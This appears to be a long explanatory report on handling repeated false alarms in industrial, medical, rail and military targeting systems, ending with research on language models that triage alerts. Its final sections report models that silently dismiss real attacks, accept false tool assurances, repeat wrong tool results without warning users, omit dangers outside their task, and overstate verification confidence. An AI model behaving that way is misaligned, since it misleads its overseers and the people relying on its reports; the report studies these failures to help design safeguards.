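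The team should therefore decide in advance which errors will trigger a review after a single case, based on the harm they could have done. The two near-collisions at Rosslyn in 2005 injured nobody, but they revealed the type of fault that later killed nine people. Likewise, a system that labels an airliner "hostile" has made a severe error even if the operator does not fire.

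## What should happen once a system is flagged for repeated false positives?

At Fort Totten, the maintenance centre opened a work order for the flickering circuit, but no one had a deadline to act on it. An organisation needs a process that ensures every reported fault leads to a repair or the system's withdrawal.

The process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, have the most developed model. A large plant can have thousands of alarms, and its operators have to keep working while engineers repair the faulty ones. The International Society of Automation (ISA) published its alarm standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009 and revised it in 2016. The International Electrotechnical Commission adapted it into an international standard, IEC 62682, whose current edition is *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). Engineers also use EEMUA 191, a guide now in its fourth edition,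 *Alarm Systems* (2024).

Britain's safety regulator, HSE, lists IEC 62682 as relevant good practice in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*. The US workplace safety regulator recognises ISA-18.2 as accepted good engineering practice, according to ISA's *From alarm floods to highly protected status*.

The standards cover alarms in industrial plants, so applying them to AI classifiers or targeting databases is a matter of judgment. The next table combines rules from these standards with US rail law and lessons from the accidents, and no single standard contains all nine steps.

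| Step | Existing rule or guidance | What goes beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report the fault through a named channel | US rail law requires action after a credible report of a false crossing warning | One channel for all crews and sites |
| 2. Assign an owner and a deadline | US rail law sets a repair deadline for some cab equipment | Deadlines for classifiers and databases |
| 3. Declare an interim state with extra checks | ISA-18.2 covers temporary suppression and removal from service | Limits on what operators may do because of an alert |
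| 4. Warn every crew using the system | US rail law requires warnings at the affected crossing | Warnings to other sites with the same system |
| 5. Find the cause | ISA-18.2 uses lists of the most frequent alarms | Separating a wrong record from a poor detector |
| 6. Fix it | ISA-18.2 requires review and approval of changes | Comparing the misses that each repair would cause |
| 7. Retest | ISA-18.2 covers testing before an alarm returns to service | Using both real targets and past false ones |
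| 8. Tell operators what changed | IEC 62682 covers training for new or modified alarms | Explaining which errors remain |
| 9. Close the case or withdraw the system | ISA-18.2 covers audits, and EEMUA 191 covers deleting alarms | Deciding the conditions in advance |

### Reporting a fault and declaring an interim state

The owner should be someone who can order a repair, because a person without that authority can only pass the report on. The deadline should also have a consequence. The Code of Federal Regulations (1999) sets such a deadline for the device in US passenger train cabs that checks whether the driver is alert. If the device is defective, staff must display a tag in the cab, and the driver must stay in constant contact with a second crew member until the next terminal. By that terminal or the next daily inspection, whichever comes first, the railway must repair the device or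 stop using that locomotive to control the train.

This rule concerns a device that has stopped working, but it would work equally well for one that gives false alarms. Under it, everyone in the cab knows about the fault, another person does the device's job, and the arrangement cannot continue indefinitely.

Process plants have several kinds of interim state. Siemens' *Improving alarm management with ISA-18.2* (2014) describes the three in the 2009 standard:

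- **Shelving:** an operator hides an alarm for a preset time, after which it reappears.
- **Out of service:** maintenance staff remove an alarm for repair, replacement or testing. They document the reason, any interim alarms and the tests it must pass before it returns.
- **Suppression by design:** the software hides an alarm automatically under specified conditions, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that is switched off.

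The control system must be able to list every shelved alarm and every alarm that is out of service. Before restarting equipment, staff should check the out-of-service list to make sure that all the alarms the equipment needs are working.

A time limit on suppressing a label greatly reduces the risk of hiding a real target. Suppose a coastal radar keeps labelling an oil platform as a hostile ship, and each day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an actual hostile ship will appear beside it. An operator who suppresses the label for eight hours has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of hiding a hostile ship. The chance rises to about 9% if the suppression lasts 900 days, about as long as the FAA's block on altitude warnings at Guam.

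Even short shelving periods add up if staff keep renewing them. Bridget Fitzpatrick, who heads the ISA's alarm committee, explains in *Alarm management life cycle* that some plants count certain alarms as a layer of protection when they calculate the risk of an accident. Plants lose that protection while the alarms are shelved or out of service. For example, if an alarm lets operators prevent 90% of a certain type of accident but is out of service a tenth of the time, they will prevent only 81%. The share they fail to prevent nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%.

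US federal regulations (eCFR) require pipeline operators to identify safety-related points with false or inhibited alarms at least once a month. A similar rule for air traffic control would have required the FAA to look at the Guam block about 30 times before the crash.

For a system that classifies targets, the best interim measure may be to keep showing the alerts but restrict how operators can act on them. A crew could still use a doubtful "hostile" label as a reason to track and investigate an aircraft, but would need a second source before firing. This preserves most of the label's value as a warning. The restriction works only if the extra check is independent of the suspected fault and someone has time to do it.

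The owner should also warn everyone who uses the system. When a US railway receives a credible report that a level crossing's warning has activated falsely, the Code of Federal Regulations' *False activation* (2010) requires it to promptly start warning road users and its own employees at that crossing. False warnings can be dangerous because drivers who have waited for a train that never came may not wait the next time.

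A warning can get lost between shifts. Siemens notes that a three-line logbook entry may leave the next operator badly prepared, and recommends letting operators attach comments to each alarm. Operators at other sites with the same software or database need the warning too, because their systems may have the same fault and they may not have noticed it.

### Who can suspend use?

"Suspending" a system can mean that operators stop acting on its alerts or that they stop seeing them. These two measures carry opposite risks, so the same person should not automatically have authority to do both.

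If acting on an alert could kill someone, any operator should be able to stop acting on that type of alert and ask for a review. Operators should resume only after a person responsible for safety has seen the test results and given approval. Hiding an alert should be harder than leaving it on when missing it could kill someone. For example, an air traffic controller might be allowed to silence one repeated warning after checking it, but not to block warnings for the whole airport.

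Industrial guidance makes similar distinctions. EEMUA covers when shelving is allowed and who may authorise suppression. IEC has separate provisions for shelving "highly managed alarms" or taking them out of service. Fitzpatrick explains that these alarms require more administration and documentation, and that plants can use the category for alarms that protect human life. Each plant decides which alarms qualify.

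Suspending a whole system can be dangerous if nothing can replace it. Patriot crews in Iraq could not turn off their missile defences, but they could have suspended automatic trust in the broadly defined anti-radiation missile class while continuing to defend against ballistic missiles. Suspending one alert type, location or software version is usually less disruptive than suspending everything, but the restriction has to be wider if the team doesn't know where the fault is.

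When operators have no practical way to suspend an alert, they tend to find workarounds. They may turn down the volume, acknowledge alarms without reading them or agree that a certain sensor is "always wrong". According to Siemens, the ISA-18.2 target is zero alarms suppressed outside approved methods.

An informal workaround is more dangerous than a declared one, even if both hide the same alerts, because other people don't know about it. A supervisor who thinks an alarm is working has no reason to arrange another check, and a new operator may trust an alarm that everyone else ignores. An informal workaround also has no end date. If operators dismiss alerts without recording why, the maintenance team loses the data it needs to find the fault, and managers may assume from the lack of complaints that the problem has gone away.

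Declaring a workaround is not enough to make it safe. The FAA's block at Guam was official, but it had no end date and no effective replacement for the warnings. Punishing operators for unofficial workarounds is also unlikely to help if the official process takes weeks, because operators will probably hide the workarounds better.

Managers may be reluctant to suspend a system when they are under pressure to deliver its output, so some decisions should not be left to them. In *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson argues that the US military needs a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. The Pentagon made Maven a formal long-term programme in March, while the inquiry into the Minab school strike was still open. According to Hudson, Maven had supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

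Hudson compares a stop rule to the "error budget" in software engineering. When a service fails more often than an agreed limit, its engineers stop releasing new versions until they understand the problem. The comparison supports setting a limit before a crisis, but an error budget copied directly would pause upgrades to Maven while strikes continued, which is not what Hudson wants. It would also allow a certain number of failures, whereas a single strike on a school should be enough to trigger a review.

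A compulsory pause also has drawbacks. Commanders would argue that losing a targeting system during a war could endanger their own forces, and an enemy might exaggerate or stage civilian harm to trigger a pause. A narrower rule could stop planned strikes that rely on the suspect data source while allowing crews to defend themselves. Commanders would then lose only the strikes they have the most time to check.

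### Finding the worst offenders

The team can start looking for the cause by listing the most frequent alarms. Siemens reports that up to 80% of a plant's alarms commonly come from 10 to 20 measuring points, which engineers call "bad actors". Repairing a few of them can greatly reduce an operator's workload.

ISA-18.2 also gives targets for the workload as a whole, based on at least 30 days of data:

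| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Alarms per operator position per day | About 150, and 300 at most |
| Share of 10-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Below 1% |
| Share of all alarms from the 10 most frequent | Below 1% to 5% |
| Alarms that stay active for more than 24 hours | Fewer than 5 a day |
| Alarms that switch rapidly on and off | None |

By this measure, Washington's Metro was overloaded before the Fort Totten crash. Its 8,000 weekly track-circuit alarms came to about 380 a day for each of three control desks, more than the maximum for a process plant. The flickering circuits also produced the kind of alarm that the standard is meant to eliminate.

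Bad actors and poor priorities can also make alarm floods (periods of very rapid alarms) more frequent and intense, as NIH's *Alarm Management* (2022) explains.

However, a list of frequent alarms does not show which errors could do the most harm. A sensor that gives 500 trivial alarms a day will top the list, while a database entry that lists a school as a barracks may produce one alert a year. The team needs a second list, ranked by the worst outcome that could follow if an operator acted on the alert or ignored it. The Minab record might have been near the top of that list, even though it would never have appeared on the first.

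Reducing the number of alarms can also become a goal in itself. Fitzpatrick gives the example of a monitor for hydrogen sulphide, a toxic gas, that keeps going off. Staff could stop the alarms by raising the monitor's alarm threshold. But the monitor may be detecting real gas that escapes whenever workers take a sample, in which case the proper fix is to change how they take samples. Raising the threshold would then improve the plant's alarm figures while workers continued to breathe the gas.

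### Why raising the threshold is not a free repair

Raising the threshold is often the quickest way to reduce false positives, because nobody has to find the cause or improve the detector. But it makes the detector miss more real targets.

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity (d′) of 2, a false-alarm rate of 16% and a miss rate of 16%. Its readings follow normal curves of equal width. Using the formula d′ = z(H) − z(F), a team that cuts the false-alarm rate to 5% gets

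z(H) = 2 + z(0.05) = 2 − 1.64 = 0.36

This gives a hit rate of 64%, so the miss rate rises from 16% to 36%. To cut false alarms to 5% without missing more targets, the team would have to raise d′ to about 2.6. The next table shows the results for 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets.

| | False alarms | Missed targets | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector (d′ = 2) | 1,584 | 16 | 5% |
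| Stricter threshold (d′ = 2) | 495 | 36 | 11% |
| Better detector (d′ = 2.6) | 495 | 16 | 15% |

The stricter threshold produces 1,089 fewer false alarms but 20 more missed targets, or about 54 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. It is better only if a miss is less than about 54 times as bad as a false alarm. Even with the stricter threshold, 89% of the remaining alerts are false, so operators may keep distrusting them.

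Raising the threshold can still be the right fix if the original setting was too lenient. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado reached that judgment about Patriot's missile criteria. Fewer alerts may also help operators respond to those that remain, which could offset some of the extra misses, but a team should test this before relying on it.

A stricter threshold may not remove the persistent false positive that prompted the complaint, because the classifier's confidence in it can be far above the threshold. If a classifier is 99% confident that a certain type of airliner is a bomber, raising the threshold from 80% to 95% will hide many weaker alerts, some of them correct, and still leave the airliner labelled as a bomber.

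### Correcting the record, improving the detector or suppressing one target

The best repair depends on the cause. If a database lists a clinic as a barracks, somebody should correct the entry. This removes one false-positive target without making the system less able to find real ones. The correction has to reach every copy of the database, and it should include a source and a date for the next review, since a building's use can change again.

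Replacing a wrong entry is usually safer than deleting it. If an analyst deletes "barracks" and leaves the site blank, someone working from an old photograph may add the label again. An entry that identifies the building as a clinic gives the next analyst a reason not to.

If the system misreads many different objects, correcting them one by one will never keep up with the new errors. The team needs a better sensor, better training data or an additional source of evidence. This is the only one of the three repairs that can reduce false alarms and misses at the same time, but it takes the longest, and a change that improves results for one type of object can make them worse for another.

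Suppressing one known false target is quick and leaves the rest of the system unchanged, but it creates a blind spot. A real ship may later appear beside the oil platform, or an army may move back into a building that a team has excluded. In war, an enemy who discovers the blind spot can exploit it.

The team can reduce this danger by suppressing a specific pattern instead of a whole area. For the platform, the rule could hide a stationary radar return of the usual size at the known coordinates, but still alert if the return moves, grows or splits in two. The rule should expire on a set date, and operators should be able to see hidden alerts on request. Even a narrow rule will fail if a real target looks just like the false one, so this method is a poor choice where a single miss would be disastrous.

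### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals have tested whether they can reduce alarms without missing emergencies. In *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (2014), Whalen, Covelle and colleagues studied a unit at Boston Medical Center where heart monitors sounded constantly. They found that most of the noise came from warnings about slow or fast heart rates. These warnings reset themselves without a nurse's response, so the same patient could set them off repeatedly.

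The hospital reclassified the warnings as "crisis" alarms, so a nurse had to check and act on each one. It also set the heart-rate limits at 45 and 130 beats a minute. The average number of weekly audible alarms fell by 89%. The researchers found no harm from missed cardiac events, and emergency calls for patients in or near cardiac arrest fell by half.

This is encouraging because the hospital did more than turn alarms off. A nurse who must respond to an alarm can also correct its cause, such as an unsuitable limit for that patient. But the study compared one unit before and after several changes, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Such emergencies are also too rare on a single unit for the fall to show that patients became safer, and the absence of known harm does not rule out a small increase in missed events.

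Drug alerts show the danger of forcing people to comply with alerts they often override. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians. It tested an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can increase the risk of bleeding. Clinicians who met the block dropped the order that triggered it in 57% of cases, compared with 14% under usual practice.

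The researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. The alert correctly identified a possible interaction, but following it was the wrong decision for these patients. An organisation that makes alerts harder to override will reduce wrongful dismissals, but it will also force operators to act on more false positives. It should first find out how many of the overrides were justified.

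The Mayo Clinic's isolation alert required a different response, because changing the software would not have changed nurses' belief that handling the alert was not their job. An alert committee therefore needs people who understand the work as well as people who understand the code. It should ask users why they override an alert before changing the alert.

Evidence about newer monitors is limited. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviewed 67 studies of devices that continuously track patients' vital signs. The devices consistently helped staff recognise deterioration earlier, but had mixed effects on the length of hospital stays and transfers to intensive care. Nurses also faced alarm overload. The review found that the benefits depend on good governance, which is plausible but not firmly established because the review did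 not assess the quality of the studies.

### Retesting, telling operators and closing the case

The team must retest a repaired system on real targets as well as past false ones. A detector that never gave an alert would pass a test of only past false alarms. After the work at Fort Totten, a circuit that had reported nonexistent trains missed almost every real train.

The test also has to include enough real targets. Suppose the team wants to know whether a repaired detector still misses 16% of them or now misses 36%. With only 10 targets, the team would expect about two misses in the first case and four in the second, and chance could easily reverse that difference. With 50, it could accept the repair if the detector misses no more than 12. A detector that misses 16% would then fail the test about 5% of the time, and one that misses 36% would pass about 5% of the time.

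The team should keep some past false positives out of the repair work and use them only for testing. Otherwise the developers may teach a classifier to recognise those particular objects without fixing the wider problem. If real targets are too rare to collect 50, the team may have to use recordings, simulations or friendly aircraft flying like attackers. These tests are less convincing because real attackers may behave differently.

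Once the system passes, staff have to make sure the version they tested is the one in use. Siemens recommends recording who made each change, when, and the old and new values, then regularly comparing the running system with the approved settings. The comparison can reveal that somebody has changed an alarm limit from 10.0 to 99.99, which would stop the alarm from ever sounding while it still looked active.

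Operators also need to know what the repair did. Otherwise, some will keep dismissing accurate alerts because of the system's old reputation, while others will assume that every fault has been fixed. A useful notice would state which false positives should stop, which may continue, how the team tested the repair, and when the extra checks end.

A notice may achieve little if nobody has to read it. Kahn and colleagues, in their 2024 policy brief, describe how Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 because the controls on its steering system might not prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla issued a software update with more prominent alerts and additional checks. The update came with an optional written summary but no training, and videos suggest that the instructions were easy to ignore. In April 2024 the US road safety regulator opened a new investigation that covered the update.

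The owner can close the case when the repair has passed its tests, operators know about it and the interim restrictions have ended. Monitoring should continue, because alarm systems often improve at first and then gradually get worse. Fitzpatrick attributes much of this decline to constant changes in the plant, such as new materials or products. Kahn and colleagues recommend that organisations regularly review their policies for automated systems as the technology changes.

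Some systems are not worth repairing. ISA-18.2's basic rule is that every alarm must require a response from the operator, so a plant should remove any alarm that never requires one. A team should withdraw a classifier if operators perform worse with it than without it, as students did with the false-alarm-prone aid in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. The team can test this by having operators judge the same kinds of cases with and without the system. It should also withdraw a system whose repair deadline has passed, unless someone with the authority to extend the deadline explains in writing why continued use is safer.

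### Legal duties as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act will make parts of this process a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, at least two qualified people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police, border and asylum uses.

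Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system as its instructions describe. If deployers have reason to think that using it as instructed could create a serious enough risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

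Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must also investigate, and they must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later search for the cause. This is good practice for any team, because a quick repair can destroy the evidence needed to understand the fault.

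These rules do not yet help anyone dealing with a faulty system. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 apply from December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and from August 2028 to AI in products covered by existing EU safety laws. The duty to report serious incidents depends on the same definition of a high-risk system, so it will have little practical effect before those dates.

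The Act will leave gaps even after those dates. A false positive counts as a serious incident only if it leads to serious harm or breaches fundamental rights, so a near miss like the one at Rosslyn might not qualify. Deployers may still have to suspend the system because of the risk, but only if someone recognises that risk. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

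Commitments on automation bias are much weaker for military systems. Kahn and colleagues describe the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. The declaration is not legally binding, but it calls for training that helps personnel understand a system's limits and reduces the risk of automation bias. It also calls for safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

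A provisional text from UN talks on autonomous weapons, dated May 2025, goes slightly further in its wording, calling for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This could cover changes to software, staffing or the time operators have, not just training. But neither passage specifies an error rate or type of incident that would require a state to stop using a system. The international laws of war still apply to every attack, with or without AI, including the duty to take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military.

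### What the US military changed after Minab

The US military has responded to the Minab school strike mainly by improving checks before an attack. US Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a September Bloomberg report. Maven can now review the intelligence behind a target again, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more publicly available information and strengthened its procedures for reviewing planned targets.

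Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select targets on its own and that human commanders decide whether to strike. Their statements do not establish how much the software influenced the decision at Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry as of 23 October.

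An AI that reviews the same intelligence again may repeat the original error. Suppose 100 target records are wrong, and half of them conflict with other military data. A re-check that catches 90% of these conflicts will find 45 of the wrong records and leave 55. Running it again will not help much with the 50 records that had no conflict, because nothing in the military's data contradicts them.

Checking targets against public information could help because that information may come from a different source. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person. If this caught 80% of the remaining 55 errors, 11 would be left.

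But the comparison would produce its own false positives. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the 9,900 correct records, analysts would have to examine 495 false anomalies to find 44 real errors. After a few hundred of these, they might start to dismiss the remaining flags. Public maps can also be wrong, and an enemy could deliberately label a military building as a school. The flags would therefore need the same monitoring as the targets.

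Maven also cannot correct outdated information in the military's official databases, according to The Yeshiva World. The main database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late, according to The Decoder. Staff had reviewed the Minab building several times without updating its entry. Target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, was optional, and it is unclear whether anyone did it before the strike.

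The reported changes neither make that vetting compulsory nor connect the analysts' tools to the official database. If a re-check finds that a "naval facility" is a school but nobody corrects the entry, the school can reappear as a target on the next list.

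## Do AI models that review alerts make the same mistakes?

A team with more alerts than it can investigate can have a language model review them first. The model receives the tool's classification and some of the evidence behind it, then either passes the alert to a person or closes it. This puts the model in the operator's role, where it can accept a wrong classification or dismiss a correct one.

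When most alerts are false, a model can dismiss real ones and still score well. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on 35 security alerts, five of them real, so a model that dismissed every alert would have scored 86%. GPT-5 classified 34 correctly and GPT-4o-mini only 18, but each dismissed one real alert. GPT-4o-mini's other 16 mistakes were false alerts that it treated as real. *ZeroFalse* (2025), which used models to filter warnings from tools that scan source code, found that smaller models missed more of the real defects.

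Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured the loss in a simulated computer network modelled on Google's. A language model removed about 90% of the false positives it was given, but it also closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks it reviewed. Applied to the 219 "hostile" labels in the air-defence example, those rates would leave about 20 of the 200 false labels and 11 to 13 of the 19 true ones. The PPV would rise from 9% to between 35% and 40%. The system would look much better to the operator, who would never see the six to eight attackers the model had removed.

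### False assurances and false warnings

*Trusting the Tool* tested whether models check the output of a static analyser, a program that examines source code without running it. The researchers collected 916 pairs of functions (short pieces of a program), each a function with a known security flaw and its repaired version. Eleven model configurations from four vendors judged functions "vulnerable" or "safe" in 16,572 audits.

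The audits differed only in the analyser's notes. Some had no notes, while others had true notes about all the risky operations, only those near the repair, or only those elsewhere. The researchers used false notes in the two remaining conditions. A false assurance was a claim that a flawed function contained the safety check it lacked, and a false alarm was a claim that a repaired function lacked the check it now had. The models could refute either claim by reading the code.

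False assurances did more damage than false alarms. A model called deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes about the relevant operations, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms improved its results on repaired functions. It correctly cleared 79% of them with false alarms, compared with 67% with true notes, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

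The researchers then fixed their hypothesis in advance and tested seven more models. On average, false assurances moved verdicts about 11 percentage points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them about 6 points away from "vulnerable". The two effects differed by 16 points on average (95% confidence interval 10 to 24). False assurances lowered the share of flaws found by 13 to 19 points in four of the seven models. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 configurations, though some models already called most functions vulnerable and could hardly move further in that direction.

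A false assurance resembles a wrong green cue in the experiments by Wiczorek and colleagues. In one experiment, doubtful alarms made people unwilling to rely on an all-clear. Most of these models instead checked the alarms and accepted the all-clear. In Meyer's terms, their main error was undue reliance, not undue compliance.

The models often accepted assurances without checking them. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of false alarms and 76% of false assurances, so it could usually detect both. But it also rejected 45% of the analyser's true warnings, compared with 2% of its true assurances. A model that checks every warning may therefore dismiss many that are right. One model, qwen-plus, was an exception to the overall pattern and disputed false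 assurances more often than false alarms.

The researchers tried several ways to make models check the assurances. These are the results for deepseek-chat:

| Change to the audit | Flawed functions found despite false assurances |
|---|---|
| Present each assurance as a claim to verify | 64% → 82% at first, then 38% → 45% on new functions |
| Print the line of code that each note cites | No effect |
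| Judge without the notes, then reconsider with them | 59% → 64% |
| Check each claim in a separate step and show which ones failed | 54% → 66% on new functions |

Rewording the assurances seemed very effective at first, but when the researchers repeated the test, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Showing where a note came from didn't help, even though the printed line contradicted the note. Committing to an answer first gave little protection against false assurances, much as cognitive forcing gave people only partial protection. But committing first was the only method that made true notes measurably useful, raising accuracy by 5 points.

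The separate check is the best supported remedy, because its gain held up in a test that the researchers specified in advance (p = 0.002). It also did not reduce accuracy when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the gain was only 6 points and may have been due to chance. These results all come from fairly short functions and notes that the researchers wrote to be refutable, so a real tool's wrong assurance could be harder to catch.

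### Following a tool despite contrary evidence

Models can accept a tool's wrong result even when their own reasoning contradicts it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models tools for searching the web, running code and delegating work to another model, then altered what the tools returned. The models repeated plausible but wrong search results in 68% of cases, and in 56% of cases where they could answer the question correctly without the tool. Four more advanced models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, repeated wrong results about half the time.

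When two Qwen models adopted a wrong result from the code tool, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and included the correct value in 64% to 73%. Yet across all models' search and code tasks, only 4.2% of the answers based on wrong results included a warning to the user. This looks like what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias, although a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what determined its answer.

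Some models often accept a tool's answer without looking for contrary evidence. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave small Qwen2.5 models a tool that classified research papers by subject. The largest model agreed with the tool at least 97.6% of the time. In 83% of cases, it read the tool's label without requesting an available score that flagged likely errors. Agreement rose with size among these small models, but Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer wrong results.

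An AI agent that follows a bad tool can do worse than one with no tool. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), an agent scored 44.8 out of 100 with sound search results, 22.3 with no results and 4.7 with persistently misleading ones. Prompting the agent to be sceptical helped only modestly.

### Dangers outside the assigned task

A model reviewing one alert may fail to report a different danger in the same data. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 radiology cases that each described a lung nodule and a separate life-threatening finding, such as trapped air compressing a lung. When told to report all significant findings, four models reported the life-threatening one almost every time. When told to give a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the life-threatening finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude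 Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

Telling the models to report only the nodule reduced all four to zero, but they were then following instructions. The nodule work-up results are more worrying because nobody had asked the models to leave anything out. The effect was weaker in 36 driving scenarios, where the hazards were more obvious.

More capable models did not reliably do better. GPT-5 omitted the finding in all nine work-ups that Shin could compare, and Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted it in more than 90%. But Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 96% of cases even when the instructions forbade this. In one answer it mentioned "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request".

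The result resembles a human omission error, in which an operator fails to report a danger when nothing directs them to it. Shin compares it to inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a task fail to notice something obvious. In one study Shin cites, 83% of radiologists searching scans for nodules did not report a gorilla that researchers had added to the image.

Although the models behaved much as people do, Shin thinks the mechanism is probably different. Human attention has a limited capacity, whereas the models may have processed the finding and treated it as outside the request. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, likewise found that four models nearly always warned against inferring cause from correlation in academic questions, but rarely when giving business advice.

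Shin's experiment also had no alerting tool that could mislead the models by failing to raise an alert. To show that models make omission errors in Skitka's sense, researchers would have to give them the same cases with a tool that raises no alert and with no tool at all.

Shin added a second model to look for omissions, and it recovered the missing finding in all 24 cases tested. It also raised a false alert in three of 24 cases with no dangerous finding. If the first model missed something in one scan out of 100, a reviewer with these error rates would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. None of the three false alerts reported an acute finding that wasn't there, so people might be able to dismiss such alerts quickly, but doing so could become a habit.

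### Does a warning about false alarms make models dismiss true ones?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have warned models that a tool often gives false alarms and then measured how many of its true alerts they dismissed. Such a study would need to include both true and false alerts and compare models' decisions with and without the warning. If the warning made models dismiss more of both, it would only have raised their threshold for accepting an alert.

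In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, labelling wrong search results as having low reliability cut the share that models adopted from 75.4% to 70.3%. No correct results had the label, so the experiment could not show whether it would make models reject those too. A prompt to compare results with prior knowledge reduced adoption of wrong results to 67.6%, but it also lowered accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%.

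Models may also give a stated base rate too much weight. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, told models what share of a set of texts was written by AI and asked them to classify each one. Most models trained to be assistants changed their answers by more than the base rate justified. The same tendency could make a model too dismissive of alerts. In the earlier example, where an alert raised the chance of a real target from 5% to 32%, a model that gave the base rate one and a half times its proper weight would put the chance at about 10%.

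Earlier cases can also shift a model's threshold for flagging errors. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three models check mathematical solutions. The share of correct solutions that the models wrongly flagged fell by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points when the conversation already contained a completed check and repair of another solution. The models flagged errors less readily, but they did not get detectably better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

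Other conditions make models too suspicious. In Chen, Zheng and colleagues' *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), five models audited another AI's restaurant recommendations. As the recommendations came with more detailed accounts of the AI's checks, the most susceptible model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. The rate barely changed for two Claude models. Labelling each piece of evidence with the restaurant it described greatly reduced these errors, so alert reviewers may also do better if each piece of evidence is labelled with the object it concerns.

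Newer models show some sign of using a track record sensibly. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) showed models ten past predictions from a person and ten from an algorithm. Most models from 2024 favoured the algorithm even when it had done worse, but newer ones, tested in January 2026, chose the better predictor more often. This suggests giving a model the tool's checked results instead of just telling it that the tool is unreliable.

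### What a model should do when a tool keeps misclassifying

Suppose a security tool has labelled a company's nightly backup as data theft for the twelfth time. A model that acts on the label without question might cut off the backup, while one that silently closes the alert would leave nobody aware of the problem. The model should say that it disagrees with the label and give its evidence, such as the transfer starting on schedule and going to the usual server. It should also say what it has not checked, such as whether the files are the usual ones.

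The model should not claim more than its checks support. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash used a verification tool that checked only whether times matched, then reported full confidence despite a problem with the locations. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 identified that a required verification tool was missing and gave the user three options for how to proceed.

The alert should stay on record as unconfirmed, with the model's reasons, even if the model moves it down the queue. People can then include it when they sample dismissed alerts.

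Fixed rules can also limit which alerts a model may close. In Canale's simulations, one policy sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only when its confidence was at least 90%. In the first three simulations, the model lost none of the 25 attacks left to its judgment, though that result is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 11%. In three new simulations, it lost four attacks.

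The model should also report the pattern to the tool's owner, through the same process a human operator would use. One report that describes what the 12 alerts have in common is more useful than 12 separate comments. A model with no memory between sessions needs access to the alert log to notice the repetition.

Until the owner decides, the model should not disable the rule or raise its threshold unless it has the authority. If a wrong response could cause serious harm and there is time to wait, it should ask a person before acting on a label it disputes. It should also keep examining new alerts of the same kind, because a thief could copy files while the backup is running.
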